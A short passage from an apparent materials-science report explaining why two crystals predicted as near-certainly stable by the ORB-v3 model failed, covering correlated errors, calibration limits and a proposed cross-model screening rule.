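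The failures were not independent. Both crystals came from the same known structure, with tungsten in place of antimony, and ORB-v3 had given each a 99.9% probability of being stable. Picking the candidates with the highest predicted probabilities tends to select those whose probabilities are too high, and an error about one structure affects every candidate derived from it. The team estimated that such grouping doubled the variance of the number of hits.

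Recalibrating on the random sample hardly changed the forecast, which became 99.8. Only three of the 595 labelled crystals had probabilities as high as those on the shortlist, so the sample contained almost no information about that range.

Checking the shortlist with other models would have worked better. Three other models gave both failed crystals a probability of 1% or less, while no model gave any other crystal on the list less than 9%. Removing every crystal that any model rated below 5% would have removed only the two failures. The team noticed this only after seeing the results, so the rule still needs a test on a new shortlist.
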